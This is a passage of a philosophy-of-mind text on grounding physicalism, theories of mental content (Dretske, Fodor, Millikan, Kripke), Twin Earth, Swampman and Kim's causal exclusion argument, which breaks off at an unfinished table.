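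Pautz also invents new names for the two relations, "zinging" and "blinging", to show how little disagreement remains without the familiar words. The usual answer is that zinging is stronger, since grounding holds with metaphysical necessity. But Schaffer defines metaphysical necessity as holding in every world with our grounding principles, and a dualist's laws also hold in every world with our laws of nature. Rabin goes further and imagines a "wolf physicalist", who accepts everything a dualist says but calls a world "metaphysically possible" only if it shares our laws of nature. This person counts zombies as impossible only because of how they use the word. Rabin suspects that Schaffer may be a dualist "in physicalist clothing". Pautz thinks this is unfair, because grounding and lawful determination are different relations, but he doesn't think anyone could find out which of them connects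 brains with feelings.

Schaffer reasonably answers that the grounding view makes nature more uniform. The known fundamental laws govern how the state of the whole universe changes over time. A law linking activity in a single brain to a feeling at the same moment would be unlike any of them. But grounding principles connect lower levels with higher ones throughout nature, so a principle about feelings would be one of many. Pautz replies that a few very general principles, such as that any things whatever compose a whole, would cover everything without a mind, while the principles for feelings would still form a long, separate list that applied only to brains.

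Pautz's chapter appears in *Grounding and Consciousness*, edited by Rabin, alongside one in which Schaffer returns to his objection that no basic law of nature could mention types of neural state. The objection doesn't apply to grounding principles, because their purpose is to link high-level things to lower ones. Pautz finds a ban on such laws hard to believe. He thinks there could be a world with a basic law that any system vanishes when it reaches a certain degree of organisation. The objection to laws about brains would then be only that they are complicated and out of place, and he thinks the grounding physicalist's principles are just as bad. Much depends on whether physics gives us good reason to expect all basic laws to be about simple things. If it does, grounding physicalism has an advantage over dualism that we would miss by only counting laws.

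Pautz also cites Rabin's chapter for a stricter idea of grounding, which requires grounding principles to be at least intelligible. This would threaten Schaffer's position in a different way, since a principle that nobody could make sense of, however much they knew, would not be a grounding principle.

Pautz concludes that physicalists ought to be identity theorists, but he isn't one himself, partly because of an argument about colour. He says that a series of tiny changes to a shade of red, however long, will only ever produce colours, never a sound. But equally small changes could turn the neural pattern for seeing red into the pattern for hearing a note. He infers that colours aren't neural patterns. An identity theorist can reply that how alike two qualities seem might depend on only a few features of the neural pattern, so that a small change in the pattern is sometimes a large change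 in the quality. Pautz is left with dualism and grounding physicalism, and he thinks there may never be enough evidence to choose between them.

### Grounding without physicalism

Grounding physicalism requires that physical facts *fully* ground feelings. One can therefore hold that Ana's ache is partly grounded in what her brain is doing and still reject physicalism. Such views are forms of grounding antiphysicalism.

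A dualist might say that the full ground of the ache is B together with a fundamental law that connects B with aches. The law is neither physical nor grounded in anything physical, so physicalism is false, though B is still part of the reason why Ana aches. If Schaffer is right that laws and principles are never grounds, this view is unstable, because removing the law from the ground leaves only B. This dualist and Schaffer then differ only over whether the connecting principle is part of the ground or just a link, and it is hard to see how an experiment could bear on that.

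Kit Fine's distinction between metaphysical and natural grounding gives the dualist another option. Natural grounding holds only with the necessity of the laws of nature. Blaesi points out that someone impressed by the explanatory gap could say that B naturally grounds the ache, and that this would be a version of dualism even if B alone were enough to ground it.

Panpsychists offer a third kind of partial grounding. Suppose that the particles in Ana's brain have very simple experiences of their own. Her ache could then be grounded in those experiences together with the particles' arrangement. The arrangement is physical, but the experiences are not, at least as most physicalists use the word. Aleksiev thinks this view has a better chance than Schaffer's of making the connection intelligible, because there are experiences on both sides of it. But William James raised a difficulty for it in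 1890. However closely you pack a hundred feelings together, he argued, each is still the feeling it always was, and nothing about the hundred explains why there should be one more that includes them all.

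## Intentional acts: how a physical state can be about something

Kim expects physicalists to have less trouble with Ana's wish to see a dentist than with her toothache. But the wish is about something, and many philosophers have doubted that a physical state could be about anything. If they are right, wishes and beliefs are a second obstacle to reduction, one that has little to do with how mental states feel.

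### Brentano's thesis

Franz Brentano brought intentionality back into philosophy in 1874. He held that every mental phenomenon has something as its object and that no physical phenomenon does. When people judge, they affirm or deny something, and when they love or hate, they love or hate something.

Having an object in this sense is an odd sort of relation. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, then Cleopatra and Caesar must both exist. But people can admire Sherlock Holmes, and Ana can want to see a dentist whom her neighbour has made up as a joke. In 1911 Brentano added a note, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes, saying that a person who is thinking must exist but the object of the thought need not. He suggested that thinking of something might be better called "quasi-relational". In 1957 Roderick Chisholm made an argument out of this:

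1. A physical relation can hold only between things that exist.
2. A thought can be about something that doesn't exist.
3. So being about something is not a physical relation between a thought and its object.

Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that Brentano originally used "intentional inexistence" to mean existence *in* the mental act, not a failure to exist. In 1874 Brentano thought that even the colours and sounds scientists study are only appearances, signs of a reality that we can't know, so imaginary objects posed no special problem for him. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (1998), his thesis implies that physical science can't replace psychology, whereas Crane insists that he was not concerned with physicalism in the modern sense. Both could be right, since a subject can need its own science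 whether or not everything is physical.

Thoughts also depend on how the thinker conceives of the things they are about. Suppose that Ana's dentist, Dr Bell, once dented her car and drove off. If Ana shakes Dr Bell's hand, she shakes the hand of the person who dented her car. But she can believe that Dr Bell is honest without believing that the person who dented her car is. This feature isn't unique to minds. In the Stanford entry's example, a compass carries information about where the North Pole is, but not about where polar bears live, even if they live at the pole.

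Chisholm's argument shows only that a thought about a unicorn isn't physically related to a unicorn. The thought might still be made up of simpler representations, of horses and horns, that are physically related to real things. A physicalist therefore needs to explain the simplest representations and then how they combine. The first explanation can't rely on meaning. A red octagon means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, but thoughts can't get their content by agreement, because people need thoughts to agree. The explanation also has to allow for mistakes, since a state that could never be wrong would hardly count as a representation.

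### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers often test these accounts on the frog. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, and according to Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes*, many of the fibres responded very selectively to the kinds of things that frogs ought to care about. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) notes that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. Only size and movement determine what it tries to eat, so it will snap at a small dark pellet flicked past it.

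A state of the frog's visual system, which we can call the snap signal, triggers the snap. If the signal represents a fly, or food, then the frog has made a mistake about the pellet. If it represents a small, dark, moving thing, then the frog saw correctly what was there but got no meal.

### Explaining aboutness by causes

The simplest causal theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why this theory is inadequate. If a fox in dim light makes Ana think "dog", the theory implies that her thought represents dogs or foxes, and so it was correct. The theory leaves no room for error, because anything that causes the thought is among the things it represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In the frog's case, the snap signal would represent flies, pellets, or anything else that ever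 set it off.

Fred Dretske began with a stricter idea, which he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1.

A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels took to ringing them, the sound would no longer indicate this. Since nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, Dretske needed another way to explain error. In 1981 he proposed that learning fixes what a state represents. A child learns to apply a mental symbol to dogs, and if she applies it to a fox after the lessons are over, she makes a mistake. Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered the symbol during the lessons, so the child might just as well have learned a symbol that means "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant dogs would explain what the child's thought is about by relying on what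 the teacher's thought is about, which also needs explaining.

Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so it is wrong when it sticks. He illustrated a difficulty with this proposal using ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide the bacteria downwards, away from the oxygen that would kill them, but someone can lure them up to their deaths with a bar magnet. Their own magnets have then misled them if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The snap signal raises the same problem. Where frogs evolved, most small, dark, moving things were edible insects, so the signal's function could be to indicate either such things or edible insects.

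In 1986 Dretske suggested that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting something can represent the thing itself and not just the signs of it. This would exclude frogs if their detector is innate, and perhaps much of human vision. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so even for people the list of signs is finite. Dretske later dropped the requirement, except for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

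Fodor's own theory explains what a thought represents by how its causal links depend on one another. A fox can make Ana think "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs lost this power, foxes would lose it too, but if Ana learned to recognise foxes, only foxes would stop making her think "dog". The fox link depends on the dog link but not the reverse, so the thought represents dogs. Applied to the frog, the theory favours the view that the snap signal represents small, dark, moving things rather than flies. If flies turned pale, they would no longer trigger the signal, but pellets still would, so flies trigger it only because they are small, dark and moving.

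But by the same reasoning, perhaps the signal represents an image on the frog's retina, since small dark things trigger it only because they cast that image. No single image plays this role for Ana, who can recognise a dog by its look, bark or smell, but then it is unclear whether there is any one link on which all the others depend. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised another difficulty in 1994. An electrode could presumably trigger the same neurons whether or not dogs did, much as surgeons can make a patient want to move a hand. In that case one cause of the thought doesn't depend on dogs at all. Critics also ask why foxes should make Ana think "dog" only because dogs do. The natural answer is that she mistakes foxes for dogs, but this assumes that her thought is about dogs.

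### Explaining aboutness by biological function

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on what it is used for. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped our ancestors survive, and a diseased heart still has this function when it can't perform it. Millikan thinks a representation can also fail to perform its function, and that this is how it can be wrong. To find out what the snap signal represents, she looks at the system that uses it, which catches prey. This system helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food in front of them, so the signal represents food, and it is wrong when the pellet triggers it.

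This theory doesn't require signals to be reliable. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that beavers have sometimes dived just in time to escape it. David Papineau developed a similar theory independently, and his *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats monkeys' alarm calls the same way. The animals that respond to a call, not the animal that makes it, determine what it means.

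Karen Neander objected that a frog's eye can't detect whether something is nutritious. Natural selection can only favour abilities that some animals have, and no frog's visual system ever responded to nutrition as such. On her theory, the snap signal represents whatever the visual system was selected for responding to, which is something small, dark and moving. Frogs can still make mistakes on this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own legs. Neander also argues that the signal doesn't represent the image on the retina, because responding to the image was a means of responding to the small dark thing, not the reverse.

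| Theory | What the snap signal represents | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? | What would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Anything that causes it | No | Nothing |
| Dretske, without the learning requirement | Undecided: an insect or a small dark thing | Undecided | A failure to indicate, whatever it should indicate |
| Fodor | A small, dark, moving thing, or its image | No | A response to something that merely resembles one |
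| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | Any response when there is no food |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | No | Snapping at a hand |

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads as a result. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, not red, even though these kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf if there were a red flag in the middle. Millikan accepts this result and says that what causes a representation need not be what it represents. On Neander's theory, the kimu see red, which is the more natural answer. However, her theory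 covers only sensory representations, so even its supporters need another account of Ana's beliefs about opening hours.

Fodor came to think that evolution can't settle what any state represents. In *Against Darwinism*, he points out that selecting frogs for catching flies is not the same as selecting them for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if all the black nuisances are flies. But natural selection, he argues, can't distinguish the two, because the same frogs survive either way. The standard reply is that the difference is causal. Hearts pump and also make a thumping noise, but they were selected for pumping because only the pumping kept anyone alive. This is a good reply for hearts but doesn't help much with frogs, because detecting small dark things and swallowing nutritious ones both helped frogs survive, the first by way of the second. *Darwin and Disjunction*, Lawrence Shapiro's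 reply to Fodor, instead appeals to foraging theory, the part of biology that explains how animals look for food. He argues that a representation counts as solving an animal's problem only under certain descriptions, and that biologists couldn't generalise about foraging otherwise.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, reports a consensus that nobody has yet solved the problem convincingly. He thinks Millikan's theory solves half of it. Dragonflies catch their prey about 95% of the time, with the help of neurons that respond to small moving targets. Millikan can explain why these neurons don't represent patterns of light, because a dragonfly can't eat a pattern of light. But the prey is nutritious, small enough to catch and not poisonous, and each of these facts helps explain why the dragonfly benefits, so the theory leaves open which of them the neurons represent.

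Daniel Dennett and Papineau think that some indeterminacy in what simple animals represent is harmless. There may be no fact about whether a frog represents flies or food, because nothing the frog does depends on the difference. This seems reasonable for frogs, but people distinguish flies from food. Ana can see a fly, know that it is nutritious and not want to eat it. She can also think about quarks, democracy and next Tuesday, even though next Tuesday hasn't caused anything. Supporters of functional theories hope to build such concepts out of simpler ones, or to explain them by the functions of our learning mechanisms, but nobody has yet shown in detail how to do this.

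### Kripke's problem about addition

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a more general doubt about whether any facts about a person determine what she means. Suppose that Ana has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, which Kripke defines like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
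x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If the sceptic is right, Ana should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both functions. She learned to add by counting, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The suggestion is obviously mad, but Kripke asks what fact about Ana makes it false.

The most promising physicalist answer is that Ana was *disposed* to say 125. If somebody had asked her last year, she would have said so, presumably because of how her brain works. Kripke has several objections. Ana's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, but addition covers all numbers. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she usually forgets to carry when she is tired, a simple dispositional theory implies that she means some other function, which she computes correctly. And if she means addition, she *ought* to say 125, but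 a disposition only determines what she *would* say.

A defender can appeal to what Ana would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no lapses. But nobody knows what a person with an infinitely large brain would say, and if "no lapses" means that she adds correctly, the account assumes what it should explain. Millikan's reply again appeals to evolution. A male hoverfly that sees a female pass turns at an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his retina. Hoverflies may never have used some angles, so many strange rules would fit every past flight. But Millikan argues that only the ordinary rule explains how the male's ancestors caught females. Her account also allows for error, because a male can fail to follow the rule. Critics answer that a rule that differs only in untried cases would have led to the same successes.

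David Lewis thought that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that, other things being equal, people's words and thoughts refer to the more natural ones. Addition is more natural than quus, so Ana means addition. If naturalness is objective, as Lewis believed, this gives the sceptic the kind of fact he asked for. It also helps Millikan, who needs a reason to prefer the ordinary rule.

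Kripke's argument applies to dualist as well as physicalist accounts of meaning. He looked for any fact, including facts about an immaterial mind, that could constitute meaning addition, and found none. He considered it desperate to say that meaning addition is a basic state unlike any other, because this leaves mysterious how a finite mind could contain something that covers infinitely many cases. The problem therefore gives dualists an advantage only if they can solve it.

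### Davidson's argument that there are no strict laws

Donald Davidson accepted that mental events are physical but denied that anybody could reduce the mental to the physical. His 1970 argument goes like this:

1. Some mental events cause physical events. Ana's wish makes her pick up the phone.
2. If one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
3. No strict law links types of mental event with types of physical event.
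4. So the law that covers Ana's wish and her movement must be a physical one, which means that her wish is a physical event.

Davidson called his view anomalous monism. It is monism because it holds that all events are physical, and anomalous because it holds that mental types don't fit into strict laws, which are laws without exceptions or clauses such as "other things being equal".

Davidson defended line 3, the controversial one, by considering how people work out what someone thinks. Suppose Ana says she wants to see a dentist but never rings the surgery. We might decide that she is frightened of the drill, or thinks the surgery is closed, or didn't mean what she said. We choose whichever explanation makes the most sense of everything else she says and does, because treating her as having beliefs at all means treating her as largely rational. Physicists don't need to assume that electrons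 are rational. If there were a strict law that anyone in brain state B wants to see a dentist, a brain scan could force us to attribute that wish to Ana even if it made no sense given the rest of her behaviour.

D'Oro, Giladi and Papazoglou, in *Non-reductivism and the Metaphilosophy of Mind*, relate this to an older tradition in the philosophy of history. W. H. Dray held that historians explain people's actions by the reasons those people had, not by laws. Otherwise we would have to explain why a believer kneels at an altar the same way we explain why a sunflower turns to the sun. D'Oro and her coauthors think Davidson is closer to this tradition than other well-known nonreductive physicalists, who mostly assume that every explanation is causal.

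A reductionist can accept line 3 without being much troubled by it. Few laws outside basic physics are strict. The laws of geology aren't, yet hardly anybody thinks that volcanoes are irreducible. On Churchland's account of reduction, a neuroscience of wishes would only have to yield something close to our everyday generalisations about them. Functionalists can also include the need for coherence by defining a wish as a state that tends to combine sensibly with a person's beliefs. If that definition works, the fact that interpretation is a rational activity doesn't show that what we interpret is more than a physical system with a certain organisation. Davidson would probably reply that no list of causes and effects could capture what it is to make sense. Nobody has written such a list, so it is hard to be sure whether he would be right.

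Others object that if the wish causes the movement because of a physical law, the fact that it is a wish seems to make no difference. Kim developed a wider argument of this kind against nonreductive physicalism.

### Two meanings of "information"

Many neuroscientists describe the brain as processing information, which can make aboutness seem fairly unmysterious. In her chapter in the collection by Vogelsang and colleagues, Falkenburg objects that "information" has two entirely different meanings. When two people talk on the phone, one phone sends information to the other by radio, and the speakers also give each other information.

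In signal theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, the amount of information in a message depends only on how improbable it is:

information in bits = −log₂ p.

If Ana's dentist sends her one of eight equally likely texts, each carries −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, whether it is "We are closed today" or "Your tooth must come out." This measure leaves out what the texts mean, which is what Ana understands when she reads them. Shannon said explicitly that the meaning of messages is irrelevant to the engineer's problem.

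Falkenburg thinks scientists move from one sense to the other by analogy, treating the brain as related to its cognitive abilities roughly as a computer is related to the information it processes. She accepts the analogy for learning, recognising patterns and controlling movement, but not for conscious understanding. We know how a computer produces its results, and it processes information only because people program it to, but nobody knows how neurons enable us to understand anything. She compares the analogy to Newton's assumption that atoms are like tiny versions of ordinary bodies, which was useful to physicists for a long time but turned out to be wrong.

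She is right about the ambiguity, and anyone who argues that brains must understand because they process information has made the mistake she describes. But Dretske and Millikan don't argue that way. Dretske started with signal theory and then introduced a separate notion of what a state indicates, as opposed to how many bits it carries. He saw that indication still wasn't understanding, because it can't be false, so he added functions. The theory may fail, as the frog example suggests, but it doesn't confuse two meanings of "information". Natural selection also offers an answer to her point about programming, since it can give a state a function without anybody intending it.

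Falkenburg could make a stronger objection. According to the Stanford entry on teleological theories, these theories usually aren't meant to explain how people grasp meanings or are conscious of them. Even a perfect theory of what the snap signal represents wouldn't explain what happens when Ana reads the text and realises that she will lose a tooth.

### Twin Earth

The theories above differ about what connects a thought with its object, but according to most of them the connection reaches outside the head. Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that it has a different clear, drinkable liquid, XYZ, in place of water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, Oscar lived on Earth and an exact duplicate of him lived on Twin Earth. (We have to ignore the fact that human bodies contain water.) Both said "water" when they were thirsty, but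 Oscar was talking about H₂O and his duplicate was talking about XYZ.

Tyler Burge and others extended Putnam's conclusion about the meanings of words to thoughts. If Oscar believes that his glass contains water, his belief is true when the glass contains H₂O and false when it contains XYZ. For his duplicate it is the other way round. The two therefore have different beliefs even though their brains are exactly alike.

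If this is right, what Ana thinks doesn't depend only on her brain, and no scan of her brain could fully reveal it. But the two planets differ physically, so the example is consistent with global supervenience.

The usual reply is that the content of a thought has two parts. The wide part depends on surroundings, and the narrow part is something that Oscar and his duplicate share. Fodor at one time described narrow content as a rule that takes us from surroundings to wide content:

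on Earth → H₂O; on Twin Earth → XYZ.

Narrow content seems to be what matters for explaining behaviour, since Oscar and his duplicate both go to the well when thirsty, and for the same reason. Chalmers's version of narrow content depends on whether a sentence would be true if our world turned out to be like each imagined situation. Oscar and his duplicate would give the same answers for "water", which both take to be roughly whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes around them.

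It is hard to say exactly what narrow content is. Fodor admitted that we can't strictly express it in words, because any word we use already has a wide content. On his account, a narrow content isn't true or false until somebody specifies the surroundings, so it is doubtful whether it is *about* anything by itself. Chalmers's version does better, since the description "clear, drinkable liquid around here" is about something, but it assumes that the meanings of the words in the description don't themselves depend on the thinker's surroundings. So part of thinking plausibly depends on the brain alone, but this part may not amount to a complete thought.

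### Swampman and the feeling of thinking

In 1987 Davidson imagined particles in a swamp coming together by coincidence to form an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman talks as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory no part of him has a function, and he has no beliefs or wishes. Most people find this hard to accept. Supporters of the theory reply that intuition doesn't show what aboutness is, just as looking and tasting like water doesn't show that XYZ is water.

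The reply is weaker if Swampman has feelings. If consciousness depends only on a person's present physical state, he can have the experience Davidson had when he saw a ripe tomato. It would then seem to him that something red was in front of him, and this seeming is already about something. Some philosophers conclude that aboutness comes from phenomenal character, a view called phenomenal intentionality. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that what it is like to see a red, round thing determines how the world would have to be for the experience to be accurate, whatever its causes or history. On this view, the snap signal is about something only if seeing the pellet feels like something to the frog, and otherwise we only talk as if the signal were about something.

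The view is plausible for vision but less so for thought. Its supporters point out that hearing a sentence in a language you know feels different from hearing it in one you don't, although the sounds are the same. But Ana believes that the surgery opens at nine even when she is asleep and feels nothing. The usual answer is that such beliefs get their content from the conscious thoughts they would lead to. Kripke also considered whether meaning addition might be a feeling as distinctive as a headache, and asked how a feeling could help anyone work out whether to answer 125 or 5. Defenders say that the experience isn't like a headache, because it is an experience *of* addition, but that seems to restate the problem. Twin Earth is less of a difficulty for the view, since its defenders can say that phenomenal character fixes the narrow part of a thought's content and the surroundings fix the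 rest.

If the view is right, there is no separate problem of aboutness. Kim could not say that wishes reduce but feelings do not, because whatever prevented the reduction of Ana's ache would also prevent the reduction of her wish. In 1995 Dretske connected the two problems in the opposite direction, arguing that phenomenal character is a matter of what the senses have the function of indicating. If he is right, an account of representation will also explain feelings, as a physicalist would want. But it would also follow that Swampman feels nothing, even with a rotten tooth and a brain exactly like that of a man in agony. Feelings would depend on the history of the species as well as on the present state of the brain, whereas researchers who look for the neural correlate of pain generally assume that pain does not depend on that history.

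## Whether an irreducible mind can cause anything

Kim thought that Davidson's difficulty with Ana's wish arises for every view on which mental states depend on the brain without reducing to it. His argument for this is the main objection to such views.

Suppose Ana puts her hand in a bucket of ice water and keeps it there until, after a minute, it hurts so much that she pulls it out. (A hot stove would be a worse example, because a spinal reflex starts to jerk the hand away before the person feels pain.) Nearly everyone would say that the pain made her move.

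### The exclusion argument

Let B again be the brain activity that goes with the pain. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, sets out the argument as five claims, which in Ana's case come to this:

1. The pain is distinct from B and from every other physical state.
2. The pain makes Ana pull her hand out, and it does so because it hurts.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
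4. Pains and brain states do not regularly overdetermine their effects, as two bullets do when either alone would have killed the victim.
5. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless the two overdetermine it.

These claims can't all be true, though each looks plausible. The movement of Ana's hand is a physical event, so by line 3 it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably B. By lines 1 and 2, the pain is another cause. By line 5, the movement is therefore overdetermined. The same reasoning applies whenever a pain makes someone act, so line 4 is false.

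Line 3 is the causal closure of the physical, the principle that physical events always have physical causes sufficient to produce them. This leaves open whether they also have other causes, so it doesn't rule out Ana's pain from the start. The words "because it hurts" are needed in line 2, since a cause can have properties that make no difference to its effect. Fred Dretske's example is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she is singing mean something, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant. Someone who identifies each particular pain with a brain event, as Davidson did, still has to show that its hurting makes a difference to what it causes, as the note's pitch does and the words' meaning doesn't.

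Kim extended the argument to cases where one mental state seems to cause another. Ana's pain also seems to make her want a towel. But this desire has a physical base, and the pain can cause the desire only by causing that base. The base has a sufficient physical cause, so the pain seems to play no more part in causing the desire than in causing the movement.

If the exclusion argument works for pains, it may also work for the causes that economists, geologists and biologists cite, since those don't appear in physics either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the generalization problem. Kim can answer that a river or a rise in prices reduces to physical things through its causal role, so it doesn't compete with them as a cause.

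Kim says the same about beliefs and wishes, and so gives up line 1 for them. He can't do this for feelings, because he thinks that no causal role captures what they are like. He gives up line 2 instead, and concludes that the intrinsic qualities of feelings cause nothing. He allows that similarities and differences between feelings have effects. On his view, Ana can stop at a red light because it looks different from a green one, but the particular way red looks to her has no effect.

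### If feelings do nothing

Epiphenomenalism is the view that mental states have physical causes but no physical effects. Thomas Huxley defended it in 1874. He thought that the feeling of willing an act doesn't cause the act and is only a "symbol" of the brain state that does. Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* illustrates the idea with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who stands in a tower at dawn and points at the town. As windows light up, alarm clocks ring and the sun rises, he imagines that he is conducting it all. For an epiphenomenalist, Ana's pain comes just before the movement without helping to cause it, as the boy's gestures come just before the lights.

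William James objected that epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings have no effects, leaves unexplained why burns and frostbite hurt while food and warmth are pleasant. On that view, natural selection could not have favoured this arrangement, since animals that enjoyed burning themselves would have done equally well as long as they still pulled away. Frank Jackson replied in 1982, when he still accepted epiphenomenalism, that evolution also produces by-products. A polar bear's coat is heavy, which doesn't help the bear, but a warm coat has to be heavy. This explains how useless feelings could exist, but it explains less well why feelings match what helps or harms the animal, since on an epiphenomenalist's account the laws linking bodies to feelings could just as easily have paired frostbite with pleasure.

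Epiphenomenalism also implies that Ana's pain isn't why she says "That hurts." She would have said it even if she had felt nothing, as long as B had occurred. An epiphenomenalist can hold that she knows about her pain by having it, without the pain causing her belief. But anyone else who takes her word for it is relying on a report that the pain didn't cause.

Some psychologists think there is experimental evidence that conscious intentions cause nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, Daniel Wegner argues that conscious willing is a product of unconscious processes, which are the real causes of action. He draws on Benjamin Libet, who reported in 1983 that brain activity preparing for a movement began about a third of a second before participants felt the intention to move. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, replies that people can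 still call off the movement after this activity has begun, so the activity doesn't determine what they do. Even if unconscious activity causes an intention, the intention can still cause the movement, just as a domino in the middle of a row is knocked over and still knocks over the next one. Libet also relied on participants' reports of when they felt the intention. If conscious intentions cause nothing, they didn't cause those reports.

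### Proportionality

Many nonreductive physicalists would rather give up line 5. Yablo imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a crimson patch. The patch's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red was irrelevant. "Red" is the better answer to what made it peck, because the pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too.

He turns this into a principle about causes. One thing screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A cause must screen off anything more specific than itself, and nothing less specific may screen it off. Red screens off crimson in this case. If Ana had been in the same pain but some of her neurons had fired in a slightly different order, she would still have pulled her hand out, so the pain screens off the exact pattern of firing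 and is a better candidate for the cause.

The principle assumes that the pain and the pattern of firing don't compete as causes, because the pattern is a specific way of being in pain. Similarly, if Socrates guzzled the hemlock, his guzzling was a way of drinking it and not a second cause of his death. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the comparison breaks down. Crimson and scarlet are ways of being red that exclude each other, since nothing can be both all over, but the physical bases of a mental state need not exclude one another. A more serious problem, at least for feelings, is that anyone who knows what crimson is can tell that it is a way of being red, but nobody can tell by reasoning that a pattern of firing is a way of hurting. Yablo's reply therefore assumes a link between firing and pain that the explanatory gap puts in doubt.

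It does better with wishes and beliefs, though these raise a problem of their own. On Twin Earth, Ana's duplicate wants XYZ instead of water and reaches for a glass just as Ana does. What they share seems enough to cause the reaching, so perhaps the wish for *water* is too specific to be its cause. Yablo answers that what goes on inside a person can also be too specific. He gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. There are countless ways of thinking of oneself as in Paris, and they have only the city in common. Any description of what goes on inside him would cover too few of these cases or include others that don't belong.

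### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reach a similar result without comparing pains to colours. They hold that a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect. If "□→" means "in the closest possible situations where this is so, that is so", then Ana's pain causes the movement when both of these are true:

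pain □→ movement;
no pain □→ no movement.

Their example of a drug shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose that 150 milligrams or more cures an illness and any smaller dose fails. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking *at least* 150 made the difference. "More than 50" fails the first condition, because 100 milligrams would not have worked, and "exactly 150" fails the second, because 200 would also have worked.

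The exact pattern of firing in Ana's brain is like "exactly 150". If that pattern hadn't occurred, a slightly different one would have, and she would still have been in pain and still have pulled her hand out. So the pain is a cause and the pattern isn't. List and Menzies call this "downwards exclusion", because the mental cause excludes the neural one. It happens when the link between the pain and the movement is realization-insensitive, meaning that small changes in the physical base wouldn't have affected the outcome. If the slightest change in firing would have left Ana in pain with her hand still in the bucket, the pattern also makes a difference, and then the pain and the pattern may both be causes. They therefore think reasoning alone can't settle the exclusion principle, since it is true of some systems and false of others.

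Kim replies that by causation he means something stronger, that one event produces or generates another. List and Menzies find this obscure. If it means only that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, then a man who takes contraceptive pills would count as causing himself not to get pregnant. But one can make the idea of production fairly concrete. Pulses travel from Ana's brain to her arm, and each stage passes something on to the next. If causing is passing something on in this way, we can reasonably ask what the pain passes on that the neurons don't, and showing that the pain makes a difference doesn't answer that question.

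Comparing the pain with an exact pattern of neural firing also makes it too easy to conclude that the pain is the cause. The best-documented case for that conclusion comes from Richard Andersen's team at Caltech, who recorded average firing rates of neurons in monkeys' brains and correctly predicted, 67.5% of the time, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of pulses can have the same average, so a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit is a better candidate for the cause than any one sequence. But the average rate is also physical, and it is about as general as the intention. If a neuroscientist describes B as a rate, it may make just as much difference to Ana's movement as her pain does. Both would then be causes, or perhaps they are the same thing.

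Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* distinguishes an exclusion principle about sufficient causes from one about difference-makers, and closure has the same two versions. If Ana's pain excludes every neural cause of her movement, the movement has a sufficient physical cause but no physical difference-maker. List and Menzies can keep line 3 as it stands, but not the stronger claim that every physical effect has a physical cause in their sense of "cause".

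### Two causes that can't come apart

Andrew Melnyk, who reviewed the book in which Kim defends the exclusion principle, offers a counterexample. Drinking five whiskies was enough to make him tipsy, and so was drinking a certain number of ounces of alcohol. These are different things, since whisky isn't pure alcohol, but they aren't independent causes like two bullets that would each have killed the same victim.

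Bennett tries to explain the difference. If two bullets overdetermine a death, either one would have killed the victim without the other. So we can ask whether Ana's hand would still have moved if B had occurred without the pain. The answer depends on what B is, and different philosophers answer differently.

| View | Closest case of B without the pain | Does the hand move? |
|---|---|---|
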